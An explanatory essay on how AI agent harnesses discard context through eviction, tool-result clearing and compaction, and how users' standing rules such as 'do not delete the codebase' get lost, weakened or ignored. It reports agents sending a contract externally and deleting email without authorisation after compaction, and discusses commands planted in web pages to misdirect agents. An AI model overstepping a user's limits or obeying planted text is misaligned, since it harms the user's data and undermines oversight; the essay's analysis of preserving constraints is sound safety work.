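# Preserving Instructions When AI Agents Discard Context

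## Why agents discard context, and why rules are at risk

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. On a long task it reads far more text than it can keep, so the software around it shortens the record as the task goes on. That record often contains standing rules, which are instructions that limit how the agent may do a task and that stay in force until someone revokes them or their scope ends. Examples are "ask me before you send anything" and "do not delete the codebase." If the shortening removes a rule, the agent carries on without it, usually with no sign that anything has changed.

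### Context, tokens and the harness

The context is all the text a language model receives when it produces its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, files, and the results of tool calls. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, but the ratio varies by model. *Claude Context Window*, a vendor's guide, puts a million tokens at roughly 750,000 words on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 555,000 on its Claude Opus 4.8. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most of the company's recent models have a window of 1 million tokens and the others 200,000, and both the text a model reads and the text it writes count towards the limit.

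The harness is the software around the model. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either an answer or a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. Codex keeps these requests stateless, meaning that OpenAI's servers do not hold the conversation between requests, so each request has to include everything the model should take into account.

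A model's behaviour in a session comes from its training, which ended before the session began, and from its context. Training may have made the model generally reluctant to destroy people's work, but it cannot have taught the model what the user asked for that morning. Even a rule in a file on the user's disk has no effect on the model until the harness or the agent loads that file into the context.

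### Why the harness throws text away

Agents can run out of space in their context window. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window before it replies to the user. Larger windows only postpone the problem. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account of an in-house system, describes workflows with large files that overran a window of 1,047,576 tokens, at which point the agent "either needs to give up, or it needs to compact". Anthropic's servers reject a request if its input alone exceeds the window.

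Long context also costs money and slows the agent, because the harness resends the history at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps the context holds 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 = 5.05 million. In general, *n* steps of *k* tokens require *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens. At that price, the 100 steps cost about $10, and 100,000 tokens of stale logs add 20 cents to every later request. Providers reduce the expense with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin says that with caching, computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. The cached text still takes up room in the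 context window.

The remaining reason to discard context is performance. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* compares a model's attention to a budget that every additional token depletes, because the model relates each token to every other. This makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, or 10 billion pairs for 100,000 tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% on longer inputs, even where the models could find every relevant fact. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports severe decline at 100,000 tokens in models with windows of a million or more. But shortening the context does not necessarily fix the decline. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents that kept their full history did better at every task length than agents whose history the experimenters had compressed, and the paper attributes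 the decline to the number of dependent steps. Performance is therefore a weaker reason to discard context than space or cost, at least when the method of cutting is crude.

A bigger context window delays running out of space but doesn't address the other reasons agents discard context. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that shortening works the same way at the 1-million-token limit.

Harnesses shorten context in two main ways. Eviction removes pieces of it, and compaction replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. The compactor is the model and prompt, or the fixed procedure, that produces the shorter version. Some systems instead use agent-directed pruning, in which the agent chooses what to remove.

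### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and its harness compacts the context once it passes 80% of the window, or 102,400 tokens. *Building an internal agent* uses the same 80% setting. The system message (the developer's or operator's instructions, which most harnesses keep unchanged) and the tool descriptions take 6,000 tokens. The user writes, "Clean up the repository, and do not delete the codebase." The rule against deletion takes 12 tokens, a generous estimate that includes formatting. The agent then reads 100,000 tokens of build logs and file listings, which brings the context to just over 106,000 tokens and triggers compaction.

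| Part of the context | Tokens before compaction | Tokens after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| System message and tool descriptions | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Goal: "clean up the repository" | 8 | in the summary |
| Rule: "do not delete the codebase" | 12 | absent |
| Logs and file listings | 100,000 | in the summary |
| Summary | none | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **106,020** | **7,000** |

The new summary might read: "Goal: clean up the repository. Progress: read the build logs and listed all directories. Next: remove files that the project does not need." This describes the task accurately, and the agent can continue the work from it. But to the model, this session is now identical to one in which the user never mentioned the codebase. Removing a large, old-looking source directory fits the stated goal, and the context contains no reason to keep it.

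The rule took up only 12 of the roughly 99,000 tokens at issue, so lack of space does not explain its omission, though it could explain the loss of a forty-page policy document. A better explanation is that compactors prioritize task continuity, as *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes. They focus on objectives, working state and next steps, and a prohibition is none of these. The rule had no bearing on reading logs and becomes relevant only when the agent is about to delete something. Anthropic's engineers warn more generally that overly aggressive compaction can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later".

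*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes the same failure in an office assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. Early in the session, a user asks the assistant to forward a draft contract to an external lawyer, and it declines and routes the message internally. It then reads files and long threads until the harness compacts the history into a summary that covers the task but omits the rule. When the user repeats the request, the same model sends the contract, and the only difference is that the rule is no longer in its context.

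In Chen's case, emailing a lawyer is an ordinary, helpful act that only the company's rule forbids, so nothing stops the assistant once that rule is gone. A coding agent, by contrast, may hesitate to wipe out a repository even without a rule against it, because of its training. Compaction most endangers local, arbitrary rules, such as a spending limit or a folder that one team wants left alone, because they exist only in the context.

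### Two questions about the missing rule

Wang and colleagues offer a definition that could help a compactor recognise the rule as something to keep. They call such a rule a side constraint, meaning that removing it leaves the goal of the task the same but changes which behaviours are acceptable. By the same test, context is disposable if removing it changes neither what the agent should achieve nor what it may do. In the example, one line of an old build log is disposable. Deleting the rule, however, would make it acceptable to erase the source code, even though the goal would still be a clean repository. A check that covered only the goal and the progress would therefore pass the faulty summary.

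The definition is hard to apply to 100,000 tokens of mixed text, because a log or a downloaded file can also contain a sentence that begins "do not delete", and a compactor has to work out whether it came from the user. Anthropic partly acknowledges this difficulty in its advice to Claude Code users. It suggests that they tell the compactor what to focus on, so that the summary keeps what they choose "instead of what the automatic pass guesses is important".

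Even if a compactor can identify every rule, it is unclear whether the system that a rule restrains should decide if the rule stays. In Claude Code, as Anthropic's engineers describe it, the harness passes the message history to the model to summarise, so the model writes the text that will later govern its own actions. In agent-directed pruning, the agent that the rules restrain also chooses what to discard. A rule against deletion makes a clean-up slower and less tidy, so a system that aims only at the clean-up has no reason to preserve it. The rule can be lost without any hostility. Chen's assistant loses its rule because the compactor concentrates on the task, but an agent trying to remove the rule would produce the same summary.

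### Why this is an alignment question

For facts about the task, managing context is mostly an engineering problem. If the summary omits the name of a failing test, the agent can run the tests again and find it. This takes a few minutes, and the delay shows up in any measure of speed or success. Losing a user's rule is also a problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and to stay within the limits people set. The agent can't recover the rule by listing files, because the user stated it only once, in a message that is gone. The agent gets no error and may finish sooner, so a measure that counts only completed clean-ups could even show an improvement.

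An agent can remain fully competent at its task after losing the rules that constrain it. Wang and colleagues write that task continuity can "conceal constraint loss". Chen criticises the earlier compaction research he surveyed for optimising task accuracy or throughput without measuring whether rules were preserved.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and reports that the company paused internal access to one such model after it showed failures that existing evaluations had not captured. generichousewife b, writing on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a passage in which OpenAI says its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run of an agent) and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer.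 The passage does not specify whether the instructions had left the context or were still there but the model no longer followed them, and the remedy would depend on which of these happened.

### Lost, distorted and ignored rules

A rule is lost when it no longer appears in the context. This happened to the codebase rule in the example, and eviction can cause the same loss without any summary. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) describes how eviction leaves the model with the task material and the latest request, but without the rule that governs them.

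A distorted rule is still in the context, but its limits have changed. *Ghost in the Context* uses the term "semantic weakening" for cases where a recap still reads like a rule but permits more than the original did. In the running example, the user told the agent never to delete the codebase, and the summary might contain "be careful when deleting important files". A search of the context would still find a rule about deletion, but the new wording lets the agent decide which files are important and then delete them carefully.

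An ignored rule is one that is still intact in the context but that the agent breaks anyway. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude treats written instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". Wang and colleagues observed ignored rules in a test they devised after an agent reportedly deleted a user's email. They asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox and to do nothing until told, and compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, 30 of 100 sessions contained unauthorised deletions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the rule. When they restated the rule directly after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions contained unauthorised deletions. Losing the rule therefore caused most of the damage, but in those 13 sessions the agent deleted email even though the rule was in its context.

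Whether a rule was lost, distorted or disregarded affects how to measure the failure and how to repair it. Retention, the share of standing rules still expressed in the context after compaction, detects lost rules, but it detects distorted ones only if the person or model doing the scoring compares their meaning closely with the original. The violation rate, the share of test runs in which the agent does what a rule forbids, does not identify why the rule was broken. Storing the rule elsewhere and reinserting it word for word addresses loss and distortion, but it does not help when the agent reads the rule and disregards it. For that case, Anthropic's documentation points users to a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can block it regardless of what the model has decided.

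## What current agents discard and what they protect

In Claude Code, a rule such as "do not delete the codebase" is more likely to survive compaction if the user writes it in the project's main instruction file than if they type it into the chat. The harness rereads that file from disk after it compacts, so the rules in it come back every time. Anthropic tells users that an instruction can disappear after compaction if they gave it only in conversation, if it is in a subfolder's instruction file that the harness has not reloaded, or if it applies to certain files and the agent has not opened one since. Where a user puts a rule therefore matters as much as how well the compactor summarises. The method of shortening also matters, because some methods never change a user's first message and others always remove it.

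### Cutting by position

The simplest way to shorten a history is to drop the oldest turns. When the history exceeds a limit set by the developer, the harness deletes turns from the start until the rest fits. This method is predictable and takes little compute because no model reads the text, but it is the worst one for a rule that the user states once at the start. If the harness in the running example kept only the 20 most recent turns, it would drop both the rule about the codebase and the request to clean up the repository at turn 21. Losing both is arguably safer than losing only the rule, because an agent that has lost its task has less reason to keep deleting things.

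A harness can instead keep the opening and latest turns and cut the middle. This preserves a rule in the opening message but loses one that the user adds at turn 30 of a 100-turn session, perhaps after seeing the agent do something alarming. It can also preserve a permission that no longer holds. If the user opens with "you may delete old branches" and takes this back at turn 40, cutting turn 40 leaves the permission in the context without the withdrawal. The agent then appears to have written permission for something the user has forbidden.

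### Clearing old tool results

Tool output fills most of the context in a long agent session. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a form of eviction that removes only this output. If the developer enables it, Anthropic's servers clear tool results, oldest first, once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. They keep the three most recent tool uses and replace each cleared result with a placeholder to show the model that something was removed. The tool calls stay in the context unless the developer chooses otherwise, and the user's messages stay unchanged. LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, offers a method that LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit* describes as mirroring Anthropic's.

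In the running example, suppose the 100,000 tokens of logs and listings came from 25 tool calls of 4,000 tokens each. Clearing all but three results leaves 12,000 tokens of tool output and reduces the whole context from about 106,000 tokens to a little over 18,000, plus the placeholders. Compaction reduced it to 7,000, about 11,000 fewer, but clearing keeps the user's message word for word, without anyone having to work out which sentence in it was a rule.

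Anthropic justifies the method by calling these results "re-fetchable," meaning that the agent can get them again, for example by listing a folder a second time. The agent can't recover a user's instruction this way. Clearing by type therefore approximates the definition of disposable content, and it usually works because tool output rarely contains anything the agent must obey.

Clearing old tool results fails to preserve a rule that arrived through a tool. An office assistant might look up the company's email policy at step 2, and by step 30 that policy is the oldest tool result and is cleared first. The record of the lookup remains, so the model can open the policy file again, but it may not do so. Developers can exempt tools by name, but this protects everything the tool returns, so exempting the file reader to keep one policy document also keeps every log the agent has opened with it.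 A developer could avoid this by giving the agent a separate tool that fetches only policies.

Clearing also cannot shrink a history that is mostly conversation, so it delays compaction but does not replace it. Each clearing invalidates part of the prompt cache, so Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear at once.

Anthropic reports that context editing improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, or by 39% when combined with a tool for saving notes. It also reports that context editing cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search evaluation. These results are about finding information and don't measure whether the agents still obeyed restrictions after context was cleared.

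### Summarising the history

When clearing is not enough, the harness compacts the context, and products differ in what triggers this. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two options that run on Anthropic's servers. The developer's program can request a summary at any time, or the API (the interface through which programs call the model) can produce one when the input reaches a set size. Anthropic recommends the first option wherever it is available. For the second, Anthropic's *Compaction*, which covers the January 2026 version, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Docker sets its agent to compact at 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the same default for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. OpenClaw (2026), an open-source personal assistant, compacts when the context nears the limit or when the model returns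 a context overflow error.

A trigger based on context size fires regardless of what the agent is about to do. In the running example, it fires after the agent has read the logs and before it starts deleting, which is about the worst time to lose the rule. A developer who controls the timing can compact at a natural break between tasks, or before the user gives instructions for the next task.

Products also differ in what they keep alongside the summary. Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) replaces the entire message history. The threshold method on Anthropic's servers drops every message before the summary, although a developer can pause it at that point and put chosen messages back. OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact, and if the cut would fall between a tool call and its result, it moves the boundary to keep them together. Keeping recent messages protects a rule the user has just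 stated, but not one in the opening message, which in a long session is always in the part that the harness summarises.

OpenAI's compaction appears to keep all earlier user messages verbatim and replace the assistant's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning with a single encrypted item. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes documentation describing this behaviour, though OpenAI may have changed it since. A sample response published by Vercel, a cloud platform, fits the description, with a user's request in plain text next to the encrypted item.

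If the description still holds, OpenAI's system keeps the rule about the codebase because the user wrote it in a message, so nothing has to recognise it as a rule. Selecting by author is simple and hard to get wrong, but it also keeps a 50,000-token log that a user pastes into the chat. Rules that did not come from a user message, such as a policy the agent read in a file, go into the encrypted item. OpenAI describes that item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can check whether the policy is still there only by watching what the agent does. OpenAI protects settings separately. If the conversation contains earlier configuration updates, the API issues a fresh one directly after the compaction item.

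| Method | When it runs | What happens to a rule in the user's first message |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest turns | At a limit the developer sets | Removed first |
| Keeping first and last turns | At a limit the developer sets | Kept word for word |
| Anthropic, clearing tool results | 100,000 tokens by default | Kept word for word |
| Anthropic, server-side compaction | 150,000 tokens by default | Survives only if the summary includes it |
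| Anthropic, SDK compaction | 100,000 tokens by default | Survives only if the summary includes it |
| OpenAI's *Compaction* | On request, or at a threshold the developer sets | Kept word for word, according to the quoted documentation |
| OpenClaw | Near the limit, or after an overflow error | Survives only if the summary includes it; the original stays on disk |

### What the compaction prompts ask for

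Where a rule survives only through the summary, much depends on the summarization prompt. The default prompt in the January 2026 version of Anthropic's server-side compaction instructs the model to write a summary that will let it continue making progress on the task, and to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention the user's instructions or anything the user has ruled out. A model could still include the codebase rule under "anything helpful", but the prompt ties helpfulness to progress, so the default reflects the same priority on task continuity that Wang and colleagues observed. Anthropic released a newer version in September 2026, which may use a different prompt.

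The SDK's default prompt is longer, with five headings, and does better on this point. Under the heading for the task, it asks for the user's core request and success criteria, and then for "Any clarifications or constraints they specified". The final heading covers the user's preferences and any promises the assistant has made. The two default prompts do much the same job, but Anthropic generally recommends the server-side method over the SDK's, even though the server-side prompt doesn't ask for the user's constraints.

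Even the SDK prompt favours information about the work over the user's prohibitions when the compactor has to choose. The compactor is instructed to be brief, but to err on the side of including information that would "prevent duplicate work or repeated mistakes". Forgetting a prohibition usually causes neither. The prompt also does not require constraints to be kept in the user's own words, so a paraphrase may weaken them. Several experiments have tried to measure how often rules survive under prompts of either kind.

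Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists what Claude Code's summary keeps: the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, files with important code snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks, and current work. A prohibition might count as part of the user's intent, but the list has no separate entry for prohibitions.

Developers can write their own compaction prompts. On Anthropic's servers, a custom prompt replaces the default, so the developer has to specify everything the model should keep. Anthropic's sample prompt tells the model to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. UK AISI gives nearly the same example for Inspect, which adds the custom text to its standard instructions. Neither sample mentions rules, and developers tend to start from samples. Claude Code users can also tell the compactor what to focus on, and Anthropic's example is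 "focus on the auth bug fix". They could also ask it to repeat every restriction they have given, if they remember to ask before the harness compacts automatically.

According to OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction*, its summaries preserve opaque identifiers exactly unless the operator turns this off. These are strings such as order numbers or file hashes, which become useless if one character changes. A similar setting for standing rules would be harder to build, because rules look like any other English sentence, while identifiers are easy to recognise by their form. An operator can at least replace the default policy with custom text.

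*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), an Anthropic tutorial, gives a full example of what a summary does to an opening message. The user asks an agent to process five customer support tickets in seven steps each. Under the heading "IMPORTANT RULES", the user tells it to handle tickets one at a time, complete every step before moving on, continue until the queue is empty, and be "thorough but efficient". Navid set the compaction threshold deliberately low, at 5,000 tokens, so the harness compacted the history twice before the agent finished the fifth ticket. The first compaction reduced the agent's input from 5,026 tokens to 2,087.

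Both summaries open with the same task line, which keeps the instruction to go one ticket at a time, the order of the steps and the instruction to continue until the queue is empty. It drops the phrase about being thorough but efficient. Most of the rules therefore survived two rounds of summarising. But these rules describe how to do the job, and an agent that lost them would not know what to do next. None of them forbids an action that would otherwise help, so the example is weak evidence about whether side constraints survive. It is also a single run in a tutorial.

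The second summary also includes a restriction that the user never gave. The agent had noticed that the company's help articles did not cover some problems, and it avoided making up policies in its drafts. In its plan for the last ticket, it wrote that the reply should not invent a policy beyond what the help articles contain. A reader who had only the summary could not tell whether the user or the agent had set this restriction. The same confusion could arise with a permission that the agent had merely assumed.

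### Instruction files, skills and memory

Harnesses protect some text by keeping it out of the message history. Claude Code does this with the system message, which therefore stays unchanged. The main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and the general rules stored next to it do enter the context, but the harness reloads them from disk after compaction, so the agent still has them even if the summary leaves them out.

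Rules for particular files or folders have weaker protection. The harness loads them when the agent opens a matching file, compaction summarises them away with everything else, and they return when the agent next opens a matching file. This works well for coding conventions, since a rule about how to write database code comes back as soon as the agent looks at database code. It works less well for prohibitions. Anthropic says such a rule loads when the agent reads, writes or edits a file, or runs a shell command that amounts to reading one, but does not list deleting a folder from the command line. A rule against deleting a folder could therefore be absent when the agent is about to delete it. Anthropic advises moving any rule that has to persist to the main file or removing its path restriction.

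A skill is a file of instructions for a particular procedure, such as publishing a release, which the agent loads when it needs it. After compaction, Claude Code restores up to the first 5,000 tokens of each skill the agent has used and up to 25,000 tokens in total, dropping the oldest skills first. An agent that has used six long skills therefore gets back only the beginnings of five. Because a warning at the bottom of a long skill would be lost, Anthropic tells authors to put the most important instructions near the top.

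Anthropic explains that right after compaction, Claude Code also reloads up to five ordinary files from the session, choosing the most recently changed. This helps the agent resume its work, but the files it is editing would displace a policy document it had only read.

Claude Code protects memory better than it protects conversation. Its auto memory consists of notes that Claude writes for itself about the project and the user's preferences and corrections. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever is less, at the start of every session and again after compaction. If a user says "remember that the tests need a local database", Claude saves this to memory. Otherwise, it decides what to record based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation.

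A restriction from the chat can therefore move into protected storage, but the agent it restricts usually decides whether to save it. Claude can also edit or delete the notes later. All sessions in the same repository on the same machine share one memory, so a temporary instruction such as "leave the tests alone today" could still restrict the agent next week if Claude saved it without the word "today".

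### Agents that choose what to keep

Some designs give the agent more control over what is kept than ordinary compaction does. Anthropic's API can combine tool-result clearing with a memory tool that lets the model write to files outside the context. As the context approaches the clearing threshold, the model receives a warning and can save what it considers important before the servers clear the old results. UK AISI builds a similar warning into Inspect. In OpenClaw, the agent writes lasting notes to disk before compaction, a step called a memory flush. Operators can turn off the flush and leave compaction on, in which case the agent loses its history without a chance to take notes.

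The research system MemGPT introduced a version of this arrangement in 2023, modelled on how an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. When the context is nearly full, the harness warns the model, which can copy information into a part of the context it can edit or into outside storage. When the context is full, the harness replaces the oldest messages with a running summary and moves them to a store that the model can search. The developer's instructions stay in a part of the context that the model cannot edit, but a user's rule has no such protection because it arrives as an ordinary message and is removed with the others. To recover the rule, the model has to search for it, even though the context may no longer show that it exists. The MemGPT paper tests the system on long conversations and the analysis of large documents, measuring whether it can find and use the right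 information.

Later research systems let the agent delete as well as save. Memory as Action, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to remove and insert text in its own working context as it completes tasks, treating these edits like any other action. In Context-Folding, from the same year, the agent opens a branch for a subtask and, when it finishes, collapses the branch into a short account of the outcome. The paper reports that on research and software tasks this agent matched or beat agents that kept their whole history, with an active context about a tenth of the size.

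Folding is less likely than free deletion to lose the user's rules, because messages from before the branch stay in place. But it can lose restrictions that the agent finds during the branch. If the agent reads in a file that another team owns a folder, that fact reaches the rest of the task only if the agent includes it in its summary of the outcome. Training in both systems mainly rewarded task success, so breaking a rule would affect the reward only if it also spoiled the result.

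Claude Code uses a related arrangement, in which the main agent can hand research to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. In Anthropic's illustration, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, which saves space in the main context. The subagent starts without the conversation history or the main session's memory. It receives a task description that the main agent writes, 120 tokens long in the illustration, and usually loads the project's CLAUDE.md, though two built-in types of subagent skip that file to save space.

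A rule that the user gave only in the chat thus reaches the subagent only if the main agent passes it on. The subagent can miss the rule even when no context window is full and the main agent still has the rule word for word, so finding it in the main conversation doesn't show that the subagent received it.

Most of these products keep the original text somewhere. OpenClaw leaves the full conversation on disk, and with Anthropic's context editing, the developer's program still holds the unmodified history. A person investigating an accident could find a discarded rule there, but the agent works from the shortened version and usually has no reason to look.

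## Can a rule be told apart from disposable content?

Current harnesses mostly protect text based on its position, who wrote it or which tool returned it, all of which a program can check without understanding the text. A harness that relies on a summary has to sort text by meaning, so its compactor needs a test for what counts as a rule. The test could be based on whether the text is phrased as a command, who supplied it, whether it helps with the task, whether a forbidden act would look allowed without it, or whether it is still in force.

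### Five tests on the running example

A compactor can't reliably identify rules by their grammatical form. If it kept every imperative, it would keep the rule "do not delete the codebase", but also many lines in the logs, such as package manager messages to run an update and script output like "do not close this window". It would miss a rule that the user phrased as a statement, such as "legal sees everything before it goes out".

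A source test classifies text by who supplied it. It sorts the whole example correctly, because the goal and the rule came from the user and everything else came from tools. It also takes little extra work, because the harness already records the source of each piece of text.

A usefulness test keeps text only if it helps the agent finish its task. Compaction prompts for progress and next steps come close to this test. The rule fails the test because the agent could tidy the repository faster without the rule.

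A permission test checks what the agent would seem free to do if the text were missing. Without the rule, deleting the source code would look like part of the clean-up, so the rule passes. Wang and colleagues state this test most clearly in their definition of a side constraint. A side constraint is a requirement or preference from the user that continues to apply to later actions in the session until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. Removing it changes which behaviours are acceptable but not the goal. In their example, a user asks an agent to email Sarah that the user will be late, "but show me the draft before sending anything from now on". The goal is to notify Sarah, and the constraint is to show drafts first, which also applies to the next email, to somebody else.

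The definition covers more than prohibitions. Wang and colleagues sort side constraints by whether they limit the system's actions, the information it may pass on, the way it reaches an answer, its choice between equally good options, or the form of its output. "Use metric units" is therefore a side constraint, just like "don't open the confidential folder".

The definition also includes a scope test, which text passes if it still applies. The codebase rule passes because the user never withdrew it. The goal passes too, so the test can't identify rules by itself, but it can exclude rules that have lapsed.

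The permission test goes wrong if a compactor applies it to one sentence at a time. If the user states the codebase rule at the start and repeats it at turn 30, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the compactor could treat both as disposable and drop them. It would have to compare what the agent is allowed to do before and after the whole cut. *Ghost in the Context* uses a criterion of this kind, under which a kept rule is sound only if it permits nothing that the original forbids. In the paper's example, an agent may not delete release artifacts unless a particular verification succeeds. A summary that bans the deletion outright is sound, but the paper counts the added strictness as a cost because the agent can't finish the clean-up even after the verification succeeds. A summary that only recommends care is unsound.

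Both versions of the permission test define the right answer but not how to find it. To apply either one, a compactor has to determine from the same mixture of messages, files and logs what the original context forbade.

### Cases that break the tests

Suppose the user mentions during the clean-up that the archive folder is the only copy. This fails the form test because it is a statement of fact, and it doesn't help advance the clean-up. But without this fact, deleting the folder looks harmless. The fact matters only when combined with a rule, such as "don't delete anything we can't restore", which the user may have stated or the model may have learned in training. If the compactor has already dropped the rule, the fact looks disposable too.

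Wang and colleagues' definition leaves out "this is the only copy", because it is neither a requirement nor a preference. They also built an extractor, a small model that collects side constraints from the user's messages and is prompted to skip background facts that do not imply a constraint on behaviour. Whether it keeps this sentence depends on whether it classifies the sentence as implying one. The source test preserves the sentence if the user typed it, but loses it if the agent read it in a backup report.

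A different problem arises when a warning fails the source test but the user would want the agent to take it into account. Suppose a developer wrote in a project's README, the file that introduces the project, not to delete the legacy folder because the billing service still loads it. The warning passes the form and permission tests but fails the source test, because it reached the agent through a tool and the developer has no authority over this task.

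The compactor can avoid this problem by keeping the warning as information. If the summary records that, according to the README, the billing service loads the legacy folder, the agent has a reason to leave the folder alone, since the user presumably doesn't want to break billing. OpenAI took this approach in the first version of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The model had to treat any instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions" (quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*).

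The same treatment works for a command planted in a web page to misdirect agents. Such a command has the same grammar as the user's rule, and it can pass the permission test, since an agent that believed it would think different acts were allowed. The source test rejects it as long as the harness still records that the text came from a web page. Planted text can also contain a false claim about who authorised it, and a compactor must not restate that claim as fact.

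Approvals make scope harder to judge. A user says "wait for my approval", reads the agent's list of proposed deletions, and replies "go ahead". Both messages are commands from the user, so the form and source tests keep both. If the user approved only the list, the first message still applies, and the agent has to ask again before it deletes anything else. In the example about Sarah, approving one draft doesn't end the constraint, because the user said "from now on".

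Wang and colleagues' extractor adds new constraints to its list and uses the old ones only to avoid duplicates. It would therefore still list "wait for my approval" after the user had lifted that restriction. This error is mild, because the agent just asks once more than it needs to. But one of the fifteen constraints the team wrote for its tests is not to ask for confirmation before running commands. If a user gives that instruction and later tells the agent to ask first from now on, the list will contain both, and the agent will have to infer from their order which one is current.

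Some rules never appear in the context because they are obvious. Hardly anyone tells an office assistant not to send the payroll file to a stranger. The model has to learn such a rule in training, so compaction can't remove it. OpenAI's account of its approach to the Model Spec addresses part of this by covering underspecified instructions in agentic work, where the model has to fill in details and control its side effects. Compaction can still remove the fact that makes an unstated rule relevant. An agent may know that it shouldn't reset a database of live customer records, but if the compactor dropped the only line in a file listing that identified the database as live, the agent has no reason not to reset it.

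The table shows what a compactor would do with each item if it used only one test.

| Item | Best treatment | Form | Source | Usefulness | Permission | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not delete the codebase" | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| "This folder is the only copy" | Keep | Drop | Keep if the user said it | Drop | Keep | Keep until a second copy exists |
| Warning in a README | Keep as information | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep | Keep while it is true |
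| Command planted in a web page | Do not keep as a rule | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep, unless the compactor checks authority | No answer |
| "Wait for my approval", after "go ahead" | Depends on what the user approved | Keep | Keep | Drop | Depends on the approval | Depends on the approval |
| An unstated, obvious rule | Rely on training | Nothing to test | Nothing to test | Nothing to test | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |

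Three of the tests work best together. The compactor can use the source test to establish who may set a rule, the permission test to find which of that person's words are rules, and the scope test to retire rules that have lapsed. Wang and colleagues' definition already combines the three, but its main gap is that it leaves out the facts that give a rule its force.

### What it costs to keep a rule

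A compactor should keep an item if the expected harm of dropping it exceeds the cost of keeping it, that is, if *p* × *H* > *n* × *c* × *m*. Here *p* is the chance that the item will matter, *H* is the harm of not having it, *n* is its number of tokens, *c* is the price of a token and *m* is the number of requests still to come.

At the earlier price of $2 per million input tokens, keeping the 12-token codebase rule for another 1,000 requests would cost 2.4 cents. If losing the codebase would do $10,000 worth of damage, the rule is worth keeping when the chance that it prevents the loss is greater than about one in 417,000. Keeping a 4,000-token tool result for the same 1,000 requests would cost $8. The agent can usually run the command again with a short delay and for less than a cent in input tokens, so it should drop the result even if it is certain to need it once more. Prompt caching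 would make both items cheaper to keep.

Rules don't take up much space either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the summaries of 100,000-token histories averaged between 349 and 857 tokens, depending on the compactor and the kind of session. Twenty rules of 12 tokens each would add 240 tokens, which is a large addition to a 349-token summary but only 0.24% of the original history.

A 40-page policy document, by contrast, comes to about 27,000 tokens at 500 words a page. That fills about a fifth of a 128,000-token window and costs about $53 over 1,000 requests. The harness might reasonably store such a document elsewhere and load the relevant page when the agent needs it. Users almost never type rules that long into a chat.

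Even at costs this low, keeping every sentence that could be a rule is risky, because the agent may obey one that has lapsed or never had any authority. With this risk added to the comparison, the compactor keeps an item as a rule only if *p* × *H* > *n* × *c* × *m* + *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance that the item isn't valid and *L* is the loss if the agent obeys it anyway.

*L* is a few minutes of the user's time if the compactor keeps a lapsed "wait for my approval", but it is the value of whatever the agent deletes if the compactor keeps a lapsed permission to delete old branches. In uncertain cases, the compactor should therefore generally keep a prohibition and drop a permission, because the user can always grant the permission again. This only works for text from someone with authority. A web page could forbid the agent to tell the user something, and obeying that prohibition would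 be risky.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, tell their extractor to discard uncertain cases. It has to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. One reason to discard uncertain cases is the number of messages. Their chat histories averaged 257 user turns per 100,000 tokens, so an extractor that mistook one message in twenty for a lasting rule would add about 13 false rules. That is probably worse than missing one preference if the model is a chatbot that answers questions, but missing a prohibition could easily be worse if it is an agent that can delete files.

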